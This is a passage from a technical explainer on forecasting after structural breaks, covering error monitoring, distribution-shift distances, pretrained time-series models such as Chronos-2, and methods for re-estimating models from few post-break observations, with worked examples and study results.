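Forecast errors are easier to work with than the counts because a threshold designed for independent data suits them almost immediately, while a threshold for correlated counts can need a long series to become accurate. The signal is equally strong in both. The counts jump by 30 and have a standard deviation of 11.5, but successive counts are correlated, so their average varies as much as if they were independent with a standard deviation of 20. The ratio is therefore 1.5, the same as for an error of 15 against noise of 10.

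Grundy and colleagues tested this in simulations. They fitted each model to 300 observations, started monitoring and introduced a change 100 observations later, repeating each case 1,000 times. For shifts in the average of seasonal data, monitoring an autoregressive model's errors detected more changes than monitoring the data, and did so sooner. For new trends, both approaches detected nearly every change, but monitoring the errors was faster. Monitoring the errors also worked better when the carry-over coefficient changed, with false alarms in fewer than 7.5% of runs. The raw-data detector overestimated the noise because it ignored the seasonal pattern, so removing that pattern first would narrow the gap.

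They then applied the method to two real series. The first was from Royal Mail, where they had only the daily errors of parcel forecasts for one delivery office. They used July to October 2020 to learn what normal errors looked like, monitored from 1 November and got an alarm on 2 December, which they took as the start of the Christmas peak. The true start date is unknown, so the delay is too. The peak also returns every year, so it is seasonal rather than a structural break, though its start date varies. The second series was the monthly share of emergency admissions in England related to gallstones. Monitoring squared errors detected a change two months after the date found by an earlier retrospective study, and monitoring plain errors detected it four months after that date. A method that refits a seasonal model after each possible break would have needed at least 24 months. Each series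 had only one change, so these cases show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

A missed alarm matters little with exponential smoothing, because it adapts to a shift after a few large errors. But monitoring only one-week errors can miss a model that still fails at longer horizons. With a carry-over coefficient of 0.9, for example, the frozen model's errors after the rule change would average only 3 for one-week forecasts but 17 for eight-week forecasts. Anyone who uses the eight-week forecasts should monitor the eight-week errors too.

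### What an alarm leaves open

If the standard deviation of the weekly shocks rises from 10 to 18 and nothing else changes, the frozen model's mean squared error is almost the same as after the rule change, so Giacomini and Rossi's test with squared errors can't distinguish the two cases. The CUSUM with a threshold of 30 would raise an alarm after about 20 weeks on average, although the errors still have a mean of zero.

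The forecaster can usually tell the two cases apart from the average and standard deviation of the new errors. In the ten weeks after the rule change, the errors average about 15, with a standard deviation of 10. After the rise in volatility, they average about 0, give or take 6, with a standard deviation of 18. She must use the new standard deviation when she tests the average. If she still used 10, the test statistic would exceed 1.96 in absolute value about 28% of the time, even with unbiased forecasts.

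For this reason, Giacomini and Rossi don't think a breakdown alone justifies changing a model that forecasts a single figure, if overestimates and underestimates matter equally. But prediction intervals are unreliable after a breakdown, whatever its cause. An alarm also has to work better than a fixed schedule. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) found that an alarm based on a model's own errors did no better than a fixed schedule with the same number of searches for a new model.

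Knowing the date of a break is a good reason to check the forecast errors closely, but it isn't evidence that accuracy has fallen. A new reporting form may change the counts very little if few people use it. Once enough time has passed, a break may also no longer affect the forecasts of a method that uses only recent data, as *SynForecast* showed with artificial series.

The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the model is still accurate. Suppose the forecast errors average 1 over weeks 2 to 11 after an announced change. The 95% interval for the true average error runs from about −5 to 7, which corresponds to a shift in the weekly count of −10 to 14. The forecaster can rule out a jump of 30 but not a jump of 12, which would be just large enough for the no-change forecast to become more accurate than her model.

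## Shifts in the inputs and pretrained forecasting models

A forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known. If the forecaster predicts eight weeks ahead, she must wait eight weeks after the first count under the new rule to score a forecast based on it. The inputs arrive every week, so teams that run forecasting models often compare incoming data with older data and investigate when the two differ a lot. This helps only if larger differences in the inputs go with larger losses of accuracy.

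### Two distances between old and new data

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which lies between 0 and 1, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For each number of reports, the forecaster finds the share of old weeks and the share of new weeks at or below it, then keeps the largest difference between the two shares. After the jump from 100 to 130, 90.3% of old weeks but only 9.7% of new ones have 115 reports or fewer. No other value gives a larger gap, so the statistic is 0.81.

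The Wasserstein-1 distance measures how far the values have moved. If both periods have the same number of weeks, she sorts each from lowest to highest, pairs the lowest old count with the lowest new one and so on, and averages the absolute differences. In general it is

W₁ = average over all u from 0 to 1 of |old quantile at u − new quantile at u|

where the quantile at 0.9, for example, is the value that 90% of weeks stay below. The rule change raises every quantile by 30, so the distance is 30 reports. It has the units of the data and no upper limit.

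The table gives both distances for several changes to the weekly count, along with the frozen autoregression's error from the second week on. That error was 100 before the change.

| Change in the process | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Wasserstein-1 | Frozen model's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rises by 10 | 0.33 | 10 | 125 |
| Average rises by 30 | 0.81 | 30 | 325 |
| Average rises by 60 | 0.99 | 60 | 1,000 |
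| Carry-over coefficient goes from 0.5 to −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 233 |
| Shocks' standard deviation falls from 10 to 5 | 0.16 | 4.6 | 25 |

For the three level shifts, the distances and the error rise together. When the coefficient turns negative, a high week tends to precede a low one, but the average and the spread stay the same. Both distances ignore the order of the weeks, so they remain at zero while the error more than doubles. Smaller shocks increase both distances even though the forecasts improve.

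Small samples add noise to the Wasserstein-1 distance. Even if nothing had changed, the distance between ten new weeks and 104 old ones would average at least 5, because the mean of ten weeks varies by about that much.

### Nine shifts in traffic data

Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested whether such distances identify harmful shifts for two pretrained forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. They used three sets of road-sensor data, covering speeds in Los Angeles, speeds in the San Francisco Bay Area, and vehicle counts in San Diego. For each sensor, the models forecast the next 12 readings from the latest 512, with no fitting. The researchers compared errors between weekdays and weekends, between peak and off-peak hours, and between two groups of sensors in different parts of the same region.

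| Data | Shift | Wasserstein-1 | Change in Chronos-2's error | Change in TimesFM's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Weekend | 4.3 | −2% | −5% |
| Los Angeles | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28% | −36% |
| Los Angeles | Other sensors | 5.5 | +19% | +21% |
| Bay Area | Weekend | 4.2 | −51% | −48% |
| Bay Area | Off-peak | 7.4 | −53% | −55% |
| Bay Area | Other sensors | 3.5 | −20% | −20% |
| San Diego | Weekend | 55.1 | +29% | +8% |
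| San Diego | Off-peak | 142.2 | −34% | −35% |
| San Diego | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26% | −26% |

The distances are in miles per hour for the first two regions and in vehicles per 15 minutes for San Diego, so they are comparable only within a region. In seven of the nine cases, neither model's mean absolute error rose. The largest shift in every region was the off-peak one, where both models became much more accurate because quiet roads are easier to forecast. The largest increase in Chronos-2's error, 29%, came with the smallest distance in its region.

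Across the nine cases, the rank correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47, with a p-value of 0.20. Part of this negative relation reflects how hard each period is for any method. When Bishi and colleagues replaced the change in error with the loss of skill against a historical-average baseline, the correlation was 0.02. San Diego weekends were still the worst case, with an error of 26.1 vehicles for Chronos-2 and 21.6 for the historical average, a skill of −0.21.

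The failure was mostly on Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error was 67% higher than on weekdays, compared with 2% higher on Sundays. The length of the input window probably explains this. In San Diego, 512 readings cover a little over five days, so a window that ends on Saturday afternoon starts on Monday and contains no earlier weekend, while a window that ends on Sunday includes all of Saturday. The researchers tried shorter windows, which did not fix the failure. A two-week window would test this explanation more directly.

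They also tried to fix the failure by training. A neural network built for traffic had a weekend error of 24.7 when trained only on weekdays and 15.6 when trained only on weekends. Training it on a weekday sample as small as the weekend one gave an error of 29.3, so the improvement came from including weekends in the training data. Adjusting Chronos-2 to each window before forecasting improved its weekday forecasts but made its weekend ones worse. A simple rule did better than either pretrained model by using the method that had been most accurate on earlier data, which was Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends.

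This evidence covers only one field, two models and nine cases, and with so few cases a moderate positive correlation could easily go undetected. Resampling whole days gave an interval of −2% to 20% for TimesFM's weekend loss, so only Chronos-2's loss was clearly above zero. The San Diego result for other sensors changes sign depending on how the researchers group the sensors. Weekends also return every week, unlike a structural break. The researchers cite an earlier study that found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and pretrained models' errors across separate datasets, so the distance may still help identify which datasets are hard to forecast.

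### Why a pure level shift can be harmless

Pretrained models have to handle series of very different sizes, so many of them standardise the input window. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the window's average m and standard deviation s.
2. Subtract m from every value and divide by s, and give the result z to the network g.
3. Convert the network's output back: forecast = m + s × g(z).

If every count in the window is 30 higher, m rises by 30 and s stays the same, so z and the network's output do not change. The forecast rises by 30, and if the outcome is also 30 higher, the error is the same as before. The Wasserstein-1 distance is 30 in this case, but the error would also stay the same if the counts and the outcome all rose by 3,000.

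If every count is 1.3 times as large, m and s both grow by that factor and z again stays the same. The forecast and its error become 1.3 times as large, and skill stays the same. For any positive a and any b, the two cases combine into one formula, where f is the whole forecasting procedure and x is the window:

f(a × x + b) = a × f(x) + b

Bishi and colleagues checked the formula on the released models. Doubling every value in a window exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts, and adding 1,000 to every value changed its error by 0.78%, which they attributed to rounding. No-change forecasts also follow the formula, so they recover quickly from a level shift. The frozen autoregression does not follow it because it contains a fixed average of 100.

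The formula explains how the distance can grow without harm, but it can't fully explain the traffic results. If it did, distances between standardised windows should have predicted the losses better, but their correlations with the losses were still negative, at −0.56 and −0.44. Standardising doesn't remove a change of pattern, such as a Saturday without a morning rush hour, and neither distance accounts for the order of the readings.

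### While the window mixes old and new data

The formula applies only if the whole window comes from the new process. Ten weeks after the rule change, a 104-week window still averages only about 103, with a standard deviation of about 14.5, so the new counts sit almost two standard deviations above the average. No window from the old process had this pattern. The standardised data don't match the old pattern again until 104 weeks after the change.

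Until then, the network forecasts about 130 if it treats the recent jump as lasting, and less if it forecasts a return to the window's average. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three pretrained models on simple artificial trends and cycles and found that the forecasts were pulled towards the past average. On a measure where 0.5 means no pull, Chronos-2 scored 0.69, Toto 0.66 and Moirai 0.80. These scores are averages over many kinds of series, including some that move in steps, so they do not show how the models respond to one lasting jump. If the same pull occurs after such a jump, forecasts will be too low for months after the rule change.

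A shorter window fills with new data sooner, which is why shifts more than 18 months old hardly affected the small neural network in *SynForecast*. Chronos-2 accepts up to 8,192 past values, or 157 years of weekly data, so by default its window would include every old count the office has.

The forecaster can also tell the model when the break happened. In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most pretrained forecasting models, on artificial series with one change each. The networks that didn't know the date of the change made very large errors when it happened and needed several new observations to recover. Even so, they came close to the best possible method for a forecaster without the date, which weights every possible date by how well it explains the data. The networks that knew the date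 in advance avoided the very large errors, but they still had to learn the new process from scratch unless it was related to the old one, in which case they also used the old data to estimate it.

Dudley and colleagues applied TabPFN, a model pretrained on tables of data, to Thai disease counts from 1980 to 2021 around changes in health policy. They added one input, the time before or after the policy change. This reduced the error by about 25% for forecasts made just before the change, which had to predict across it. The gain faded afterwards because the recent data already showed the new level. Every version of the model, including the one without the date, also received the expected direction of the effect, so the experiment measures how much the date helps when that direction is already known.

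### Do pretrained models remove the need to refit?

A pretrained model has no stored average for the office's series, so the forecaster has nothing to re-estimate in it after a level shift. It recalculates the level from the window at every forecast origin, as a model that she refits every week would. However, its rules for using the window are fixed and come from other series.

These rules often beat methods fitted to the series itself. In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Tan Jerome and Simon (2026) compared six pretrained models with seasonal no-change, exponential smoothing, an automatically chosen autoregressive model and a tree-based machine-learning method. They used 30 datasets and 8,100 runs, and trained the fitted methods on between 2% and 100% of the available training data. For each dataset, they looked for the smallest amount of data at which the best fitted method matched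 the best pretrained model.

On 16 datasets, the fitted methods never caught up. On six, they got ahead with at most 5% of the data (21 to 6,324 observations). Those six were mostly smooth series in which each value is close to the last, so simple extrapolation is hard to beat. On the other eight, the fitted methods needed at least 20% of the data to get ahead, and on two of those they later fell behind again.

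Tan Jerome and Simon derive a rule for short series. With fewer than 700 training observations and at least slight seasonality, a forecaster should start with a pretrained model and compare it with fitted methods again as data accumulate. Ten datasets met this condition. With less than a fifth of the history, the fitted methods did worse than the pretrained models on four of them, and there were too few observations to fit them on the other six. The fitted methods later overtook the pretrained models on five of the ten. For one set of monthly series, the scaled error with the full history was 0.60 for the fitted autoregressive model and 2.06 for the best pretrained one. Outside this rule, the researchers could not predict from a dataset's features which group it would belong to. Their classifier was right 40% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the largest group.

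The rule does not cover the weekly count, which has no seasonal pattern. The study also contains no tests of structural breaks. Every model, pretrained or fitted, received the full history before the test period when it made its forecasts, and only the amount of training data varied. A forecaster with ten weeks of data since a break has a short history from the current process and a long one from the old process, and none of the 8,100 runs tested that combination. The comparison also uses the best pretrained model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight, so someone who has to choose one in advance will do worse.

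Fine-tuning, which continues a pretrained model's training on the target series, is the closest equivalent to refitting. The evidence on whether it improves accuracy conflicts. Tan Jerome and Simon used a light form that trains a small set of added weights. It improved accuracy by more than 5% on three datasets, reduced it by more than 5% on 11, and made errors up to 52% larger on short series. *Modèles de Fondation et Ajustement* (2025) found that fine-tuning generally helped, especially at long horizons. The difference may come partly from the length of the series, since a model fine-tuned on 50 observations can easily learn their noise. This is a risk right after a break, when the new data are that short.

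When plenty of data are available, models trained for the task can still be clearly better than pretrained ones. The three neural networks that Bishi and colleagues trained on traffic data had lower errors than both pretrained models in all three regions. In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) forecast the flow of 1,582 German rivers from weather data and measured skill relative to predicting each river's average flow. The median score was 0.68 for Chronos-2 without fine-tuning and 0.90 for a specialised set of neural networks. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 closed the gap. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) found that Chronos-2 was accurate without fine-tuning but weaker on rare events and long horizons, and concluded that the lowest errors required continual retraining.

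### Real breaks, and data the model has already seen

*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tests pretrained models before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. The models forecast annual growth one quarter ahead for New Zealand's GDP and three of its sectors. The table shows scaled errors for total GDP after the pandemic, from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024.

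| Method | Scaled error |
|---|---|
| Moirai (small and medium versions) | 0.53–0.54 |
| No-change | 0.87 |
| Chronos (three versions) | 0.89–0.96 |
| Autoregressive model | 1.71 |
| TimeGPT | 2.52 |

Jetwiriyanon and colleagues conclude that pretrained models recover faster than classical ones. Their results support this for Moirai, and for Chronos when compared with the autoregressive model. But the no-change forecast was slightly more accurate than Chronos and far more accurate than TimeGPT. The period covers only seven quarters, and Moirai's advantage over the no-change forecast was not significant at the 5% level.

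Moirai's results during the pandemic are surprisingly good. From 2020 to 2022, its largest version had a mean absolute error of 2.5 percentage points for GDP growth, compared with 6.4 for a no-change forecast. Part of this lead can be legitimate, because a collapse in one quarter raises annual growth four quarters later. But nobody could have forecast the first lockdown from earlier GDP figures, so a lead this large raises the question of whether the model's training data included these figures or closely related ones.

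Such leakage is a common problem. Bishi and colleagues note that the public collection used to pretrain Moirai contains exact copies of two of their three traffic datasets. The training data of the two models they tested are not public. They also cite an audit, *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), which reports that all but a small fraction of benchmark datasets appear in at least one pretraining collection. Tests on famous past breaks are especially vulnerable to leakage, because the training data of a model trained in 2024 may include the series after the break.

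*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) recommends testing a pretrained model on outcomes that appeared only after its documented training cutoff. Outcomes from the weeks after a newly announced break meet this condition if the model was released before the break.

Pretrained models also do well on recent data. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026) forecast Polish electricity figures from 2024–25, a period chosen to avoid leakage. Twelve hours ahead, the best pretrained models had percentage errors of about 4%, against 14% for a simple autoregressive model. However, the baselines did not include a seasonal no-change forecast, the natural one for electricity. For daily prices of an American share fund, where little is predictable, a random walk was as accurate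 as the pretrained models one day ahead.

### The case against universal models

Dai and colleagues, who proposed time to recovery as a measure, argue from four main premises that no single pretrained model can serve all kinds of time series.

Dai and colleagues begin by claiming that time series follow no common rules. Images all obey the laws of optics, but a heartbeat, a share price and a turbine's vibration have only their data format in common. A reading that drops to zero and stays there may mean a broken sensor in a battery or a shop that has closed for the night. From this, they derive a theorem that the number of examples needed to learn to forecast every possible series grows exponentially with the length of the series.

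The theorem describes the worst case over all conceivable series, but real series tend to have trends, seasons and some persistence. At least one rule also holds for all forecasting, which is that converting a series from kilowatts to megawatts must convert the forecast in the same way. A model that standardises its window obeys this rule. Dai and colleagues accept that related fields, such as electricity demand and traffic, can share a model, so the disagreement is about how much different fields have in common. Tan Jerome and Simon's results on 16 datasets suggest that they often have enough in common to be useful.

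Their next premise is that identical recent data can come from different processes. The values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 may be a share price drifting upwards, which will probably continue to about 6, or a machine approaching a target of 10, which will slow down. A model given only the numbers has to average the two forecasts. The example is inexact because their rule for the machine would produce roughly 1, 2, 2.9, 3.7, 4.4, but with some noise, five values would not be enough to distinguish the two processes. A longer window is often enough. When it isn't, a weighted average is the right response to the missing information because it has the lowest expected squared error, as Dudley and colleagues' theory assumes.

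The third premise is that a model trained on conflicting fields becomes a compute-heavy smoothing filter. Dai and colleagues call this an open hypothesis. Ghoroghchian and colleagues measured a pull towards the average, which is consistent with it. But Chronos-2 beats exponential smoothing and similar methods by a wide margin on benchmarks, which is evidence against the hypothesis's strongest form. Dai and colleagues attribute much of that margin to leakage and to error measures that favor smooth forecasts.

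The last premise is that if an outside intervention, such as a new law or reporting rule, changes the outcome and leaves no trace in the history, any model that uses only the history has a minimum error. This is correct. Suppose the weekly count jumped by 30 without warning in one week out of a hundred. In any week when a jump could arrive, the best possible forecast from past counts would have a mean squared error of about 109 instead of 100, even if it adapted perfectly after each jump. But the same limit applies to an autoregression fitted to a single series, so it is a reason to give models outside information whether or not they are universal.

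Some pretrained models accept such information. Ansari and colleagues give one illustrative example, a shop that closes for a long period. Without further inputs, Chronos-2 became very uncertain during the closure, but with an input for "open" or "closed" it forecast the closure and the reopening well. Ghoroghchian and colleagues ran a more severe test of inputs, using water levels at two points on the Delaware River about 14 hours apart. Adding the upstream level reduced the error of a tiny linear model by 24% but that of Chronos-2 by only 6%, although the two ended up almost equally accurate.

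*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests how much outside inputs can help a model forecast events unlike those in its data. Its 37,665 tasks come from simulated data centres, power grids, roads and water networks. In each task, past events change some inputs and the series responds. The model then forecasts the response to one more event, given that event's input values in advance. When the new event repeated an old one, every model's skill relative to a no-change forecast was between 48% and 85%. When the inputs went beyond their past range, skill fell to between −7% and 50%. Simple regressions lost the most skill, and a longer record of events helped.

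A new reporting rule is harder still, because the office may never have changed its rule before. An input that has always been 0 and now becomes 1 marks the date of the change but not its size, which has to come from an overlap period or from the first new counts. Dai and colleagues propose a separate component that reads outside information and chooses a suitable model. The San Diego rule that switched methods at weekends is a simple version of this, using the calendar as the outside information. It worked because the researchers could compare the methods on earlier weekends. In the first week of a new reporting rule, the forecaster has no comparable data.

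## Re-estimating a model from few observations after the break

Ten weeks after the rule change, the forecaster has ten counts from the new process and hundreds from the old one. If she refits her model to the new counts alone, chance variation will distort the estimates. Adding the old counts makes the estimates steadier but pulls them towards the old process. Methods for refitting after a break differ mainly in how they handle this trade-off between variance and bias.

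### When old data still help

The trade-off is simplest for an average of independent observations. Suppose a forecaster has 100 observations from before the break and 10 from after it, each with random noise of standard deviation 10. The average shifted at the break, and she wants to estimate the new one.

The 10 new observations give an unbiased estimate with a mean squared error of 100 ÷ 10 = 10. If she pools all 110 observations, the noise contributes only 100 ÷ 110 = 0.9, but the estimate misses by 100/110 of the shift:

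error from pooling = (100 ÷ 110 × shift)² + 0.9

This equals 10 when the shift is about 3.3, so pooling is more accurate for smaller shifts. In general, pooling beats using only the new data when

shift² < noise variance × (1 ÷ old observations + 1 ÷ new observations)

The variance of the difference between the two group averages is 100 × (1/100 + 1/10) = 11, so pooling is better whenever the shift is smaller than the typical error in measuring it, about 3.3.

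She can also mix the two averages, giving the old one a weight w and the new one 1 − w. The error is then

w² × (shift² + 1) + (1 − w)² × 10

where the 1 is the noise in the old average. The error is smallest when

w = 10 ÷ (shift² + 11)

For a shift of 5, the best weight on the old average is 10 ÷ 36, or 0.28. That weight gives a mean squared estimation error of 7.2, compared with 10 for the new data alone and 21.6 for pooling. The noise in the next observation adds 100 to each figure, so the mean squared forecast errors are 107.2, 110 and 121.6.

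For a shift of 30, the best weight on the old average is only 0.01, so the old data are almost useless unless she can convert them to the new rule. Suppose an overlap period lets her convert the old average with a typical error of 3. The remaining shift is then about 3, so the formula gives the converted average a weight of one half, and the estimation error falls from 10 to 5.

### When the shift itself is uncertain

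Without such outside evidence, she has to estimate the shift from the same few observations, as the difference between the two averages. That difference has a standard deviation of 3.3. If the true shift is 5, the estimate will fall between 1.7 and 8.3 about two-thirds of the time, and over that range the formula's weight on the old average falls from 0.72 to 0.13.

| True shift | New data only | Pooling | Best weight, shift known | Same formula, shift estimated |
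|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| 3.3 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 21.6 | 7.2 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 83.6 | 9.1 | 12.2 |
| 30 | 10 | 745 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

At a shift of 5, having to estimate the shift removes the whole gain from using the old data, and at 10 the forecaster would do better to ignore the old data. This happens because an error in the new average also distorts the weights. If chance makes the new average too low, it is closer to the old one, so the formula gives the old average more weight, which pulls the estimate even lower.

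Boot and Pick (2017) extend the comparison to regression models in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting*. They test whether a break is large enough for the new data alone to forecast better than all the data. This requires a larger difference than detecting any break at all, so if the break date is known, the squared difference divided by its variance must exceed 7.00 instead of the usual 3.84. In the example, the two averages would have to differ by 8.8 instead of 6.5.

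If the break date is unknown, the forecaster may start her window too early and include old data, or too late and leave out new data. Boot and Pick calculate that, in this case, a break early in the sample must exceed three standard deviations of the estimated difference before the new data alone give better forecasts. The threshold is lower for later breaks, but it stays above the one standard deviation that applies when the date is known.

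They tested this on 130 monthly US economic series, using ten-year windows and simple autoregressions. A standard test found a break in 22% of the windows, while theirs found one in about 10%. Forecasts that followed their test had a mean squared error about 5% lower, averaged over the series in which at least one test found a break. Pick's summary, *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?*, connects this to a 1996 finding by the economists James Stock and Mark Watson that many US series had breaks but modelling them brought little benefit.

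Half of each deviation in the office's weekly counts carries over to the next week, so ten weeks of counts contain less information about the average than ten independent weeks would. This raises the break-even shift from 3.3 to about 6. The rule change moved the average by 30, so she should clearly estimate the new level from new data. It is less obvious how to treat smaller changes and the parts of the model that may not have changed.

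### Windows, weights and averages

The simplest method is to fit the model only to data from after the break (a post-break window). This is the best choice when the shift is large, the break date is known and the model has few parameters relative to the number of new observations.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that including some data from before the break can be optimal. In the example with a shift of 5, the best window starts two or three observations before the break, and the estimation error falls from 10 to 9.0. Extending the window makes sense for moderate shifts, but it requires an estimate of the shift's size, which is the same problem the weights have.

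A window also uses old data crudely, giving two or three old observations full weight and the rest of the 100 none. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal forecasts in the presence of structural breaks*, show that the best weights are the same for all observations on the same side of the break. In the example, each new observation counts 26 times as much as each old one. Spreading the weight over all 100 old observations averages out their noise, which lowers the error to 7.2. When the break date is uncertain, Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich recommend weights that allow for many possible dates.

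Exponential down-weighting reduces each observation's weight by a fixed percentage each period. It suits a process that changes a little all the time, and Pesaran and colleagues find that the best weights for continuous change are largely of this kind. After a single jump, its accuracy depends on the rate. At 5% per period, the data from before the jump still have 60% of the weight after ten new observations, while at 30% they have only 3%.

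Averaging over windows means fitting the model to every possible window that ends today and averaging the forecasts. In the example, the old data get about 70% of the weight. The estimation error is 1.8 with no shift and 13.9 with a shift of 5, which is between the results for pooling and for new data alone. With a shift of 30 it is 437, far worse than using only the new data. Altansukh and Osborn (2021), in *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*, similarly summarise earlier research as showing that averaging does well when breaks are small, frequent or recent, and can do poorly when they are large. They propose averaging only over windows that start at a plausible break date, which leaves out most of the old data when the evidence for the date is clear.

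Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, compared several of these methods just after a break. They also tested a method that monitors the series for a break with a cumulative-sum test. After an alarm, it waits five periods and then mixes forecasts from all the data with forecasts from data since the alarm, gradually shifting weight to the latter. In one simulation, the level shifted at observation 110, and forecasts ran from observation 100 to 150. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to a model fitted to all the data, so values below 1 are improvements.

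| Method | No shift | Shift of 0.4 standard deviations | 0.8 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 20 observations | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Latest 60 observations | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Down-weighting by 5% per period | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Mean of down-weighting by 10%, 20% and 30% | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Monitoring, then mixing over 20 periods | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

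The short window is best for large shifts but does 9% worse when nothing has changed. Monitoring almost never makes forecasts worse, but it improves them little because the alarm comes late and the weight on the new data grows slowly. A forecaster who has been told the date of the break can skip detection and start shifting weight to the new data immediately, so these results probably understate how much the mixing could help her.

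Eklund and colleagues then applied the methods to 94 British and 97 American quarterly series. Tests on the full data found breaks in 33 of the British series but only 6 of the American ones. For Britain in 2000–2008, averaging over windows reduced the error by 10% on average, and monitoring by 2–3%. For the United States in 1975–1986, every method did worse on average than using all the data, and averaging over windows was significantly worse in 12 series and significantly better in none.

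Another approach is to model the breaks explicitly, treating the parameters after a break as the old parameters plus a random change of unknown size. This also puts some weight on the old data. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011), in *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series*, compared ten such models with seven simpler ones, including rolling windows, on 60 US series from 1959 to 2011. In forecasts of quarterly series one quarter ahead, a break model had the lowest squared error in 85% of cases, but chance alone would put one first in about 59% of cases because ten of the seventeen models were break models. The best break model's error was on average only 1.3% below that of the best simple model, and the difference was not significant.

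The result reversed when Bauwens and colleagues scored the whole forecast distribution instead of a single predicted value. Simple models, mostly rolling windows, then did best in about 80% of the quarterly series and almost all the monthly ones. They found no method that was best for every series, and recommend designing a break model for each one instead of applying one automatically.

### Re-estimating only what changed

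All these methods treat the model as a whole, but a break may change only part of it. The office's rule change moved the average and left the carry-over coefficient at 0.5. If the forecaster refits both to ten new weeks, the estimated coefficient averages roughly 0.25, because short samples bias it towards zero. Her mean squared error one week ahead is at least 120. If she instead adds a step variable, the input that switches from 0 to 1 on the announced date, she estimates the coefficient from all the weeks and only the new level from the ten new ones. For n new weeks, the error is approximately

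100 + 100 ÷ (n + 3) + 1

where the final 1 comes from estimating the coefficient. That gives about 109 after ten weeks, compared with 133 for no-change and 325 for the frozen model. Even after a single new week it is about 126.

After ten weeks, her estimate of the new average is still typically off by five or six reports. As with a splicing error, only half of that enters a one-week forecast, but nearly all of it enters a forecast for next year.

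Clements and Hendry argue that a break is as much a feature of the model as of the process. An autoregression with fixed parameters breaks when the parameters of the process change. If the forecaster adds the step variable and its product with each input, the extended model has constant parameters throughout. But each added term has to be estimated from the new data, and including all of them amounts to refitting the coefficients on the new data alone. Altansukh and Osborn suggest a compromise. They test whether each coefficient changed, hold the one with the least significant change constant, refit, and repeat until all the remaining changes are significant.

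Bauwens and colleagues give some support for keeping the carry-over (autoregressive) coefficient. In the series whose estimates they print, the variance of the shocks changed most between periods and the coefficient was more stable, with some exceptions. A step variable fails if the coefficient did change. It also has the wrong form if the new rule raises every count by 30%, in which case she should model the logarithm of the count.

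If she cannot refit the model, for example because a supplier runs it, she can leave it frozen and correct its intercept, as described earlier, by adding the average of its errors since the break. She should leave out the first week, when the error was unusually large. After ten weeks she has nine usable errors, and her mean squared error is 100 + 100 ÷ 9, or about 111, almost as low as with the step variable. Longer horizons need their own, larger corrections. A constant correction is wrong if the size of the error depends on the latest count, as it does when the coefficient has changed.

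### Shifts that arrive gradually

A step variable assumes that the whole shift happens at once. If offices adopt the new form one by one, the average climbs over several months, and a step fitted early in the transition is too small. Katz (2026), in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, replaces the step with an S-shaped curve that starts at 0 on the known break date and rises towards 1:

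average = old average + shift × curve

The data determine the size of the shift and the curve's position and speed. At a moderate speed, for example, 15% of the shift might have occurred after one month, 48% after three and 84% after six. The average weekly count would then be about 104 after one month and 125 after six.

Katz, a forecaster at Airbnb, applied this to the company's bookings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The first data set gives the monthly share of bookings in each of ten lead-time groups for four world regions. Lead time is the delay between a booking and the month in which Airbnb recognises its fee. Lead times shortened from March 2020. The models produced forecasts from July 2020 to January 2021, with only four to ten months of data since the break. The second data set gives the shares of seven lengths of stay in three regions.

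The table compares a model with no break, one with a step and one with the gradual curve. Error is the distance between the forecast and actual shares, measured on the logarithms of their ratios. Coverage is the percentage of outcomes inside their 80% prediction intervals, so it should be close to 80%.

| Data and horizon | Error: no break | Error: step | Error: gradual | Coverage: no break | Coverage: step | Coverage: gradual |
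|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead times, 1 month | 1.21 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 54% | 66% | 80% |
| Lead times, 6 months | 1.07 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 44% | 56% | 75% |
| Lengths of stay, 1 month | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 67% | 83% | 86% |
| Lengths of stay, 6 months | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 81% | 80% | 78% |

In forecasts of lead times one month ahead, the step and the curve were about equally accurate, but the curve gave much better intervals, probably because it allows for uncertainty about how far the transition has gone. Six months ahead, when most of the transition was over, the step was more accurate. The step also forecast lengths of stay better. Stays of four weeks or more became much more common in mid-2020 and then partly fell back, and a curve that can only rise cannot follow that reversal. In Katz's simulations, coverage fell from 79% to 73% when 80% of the shift later reversed.

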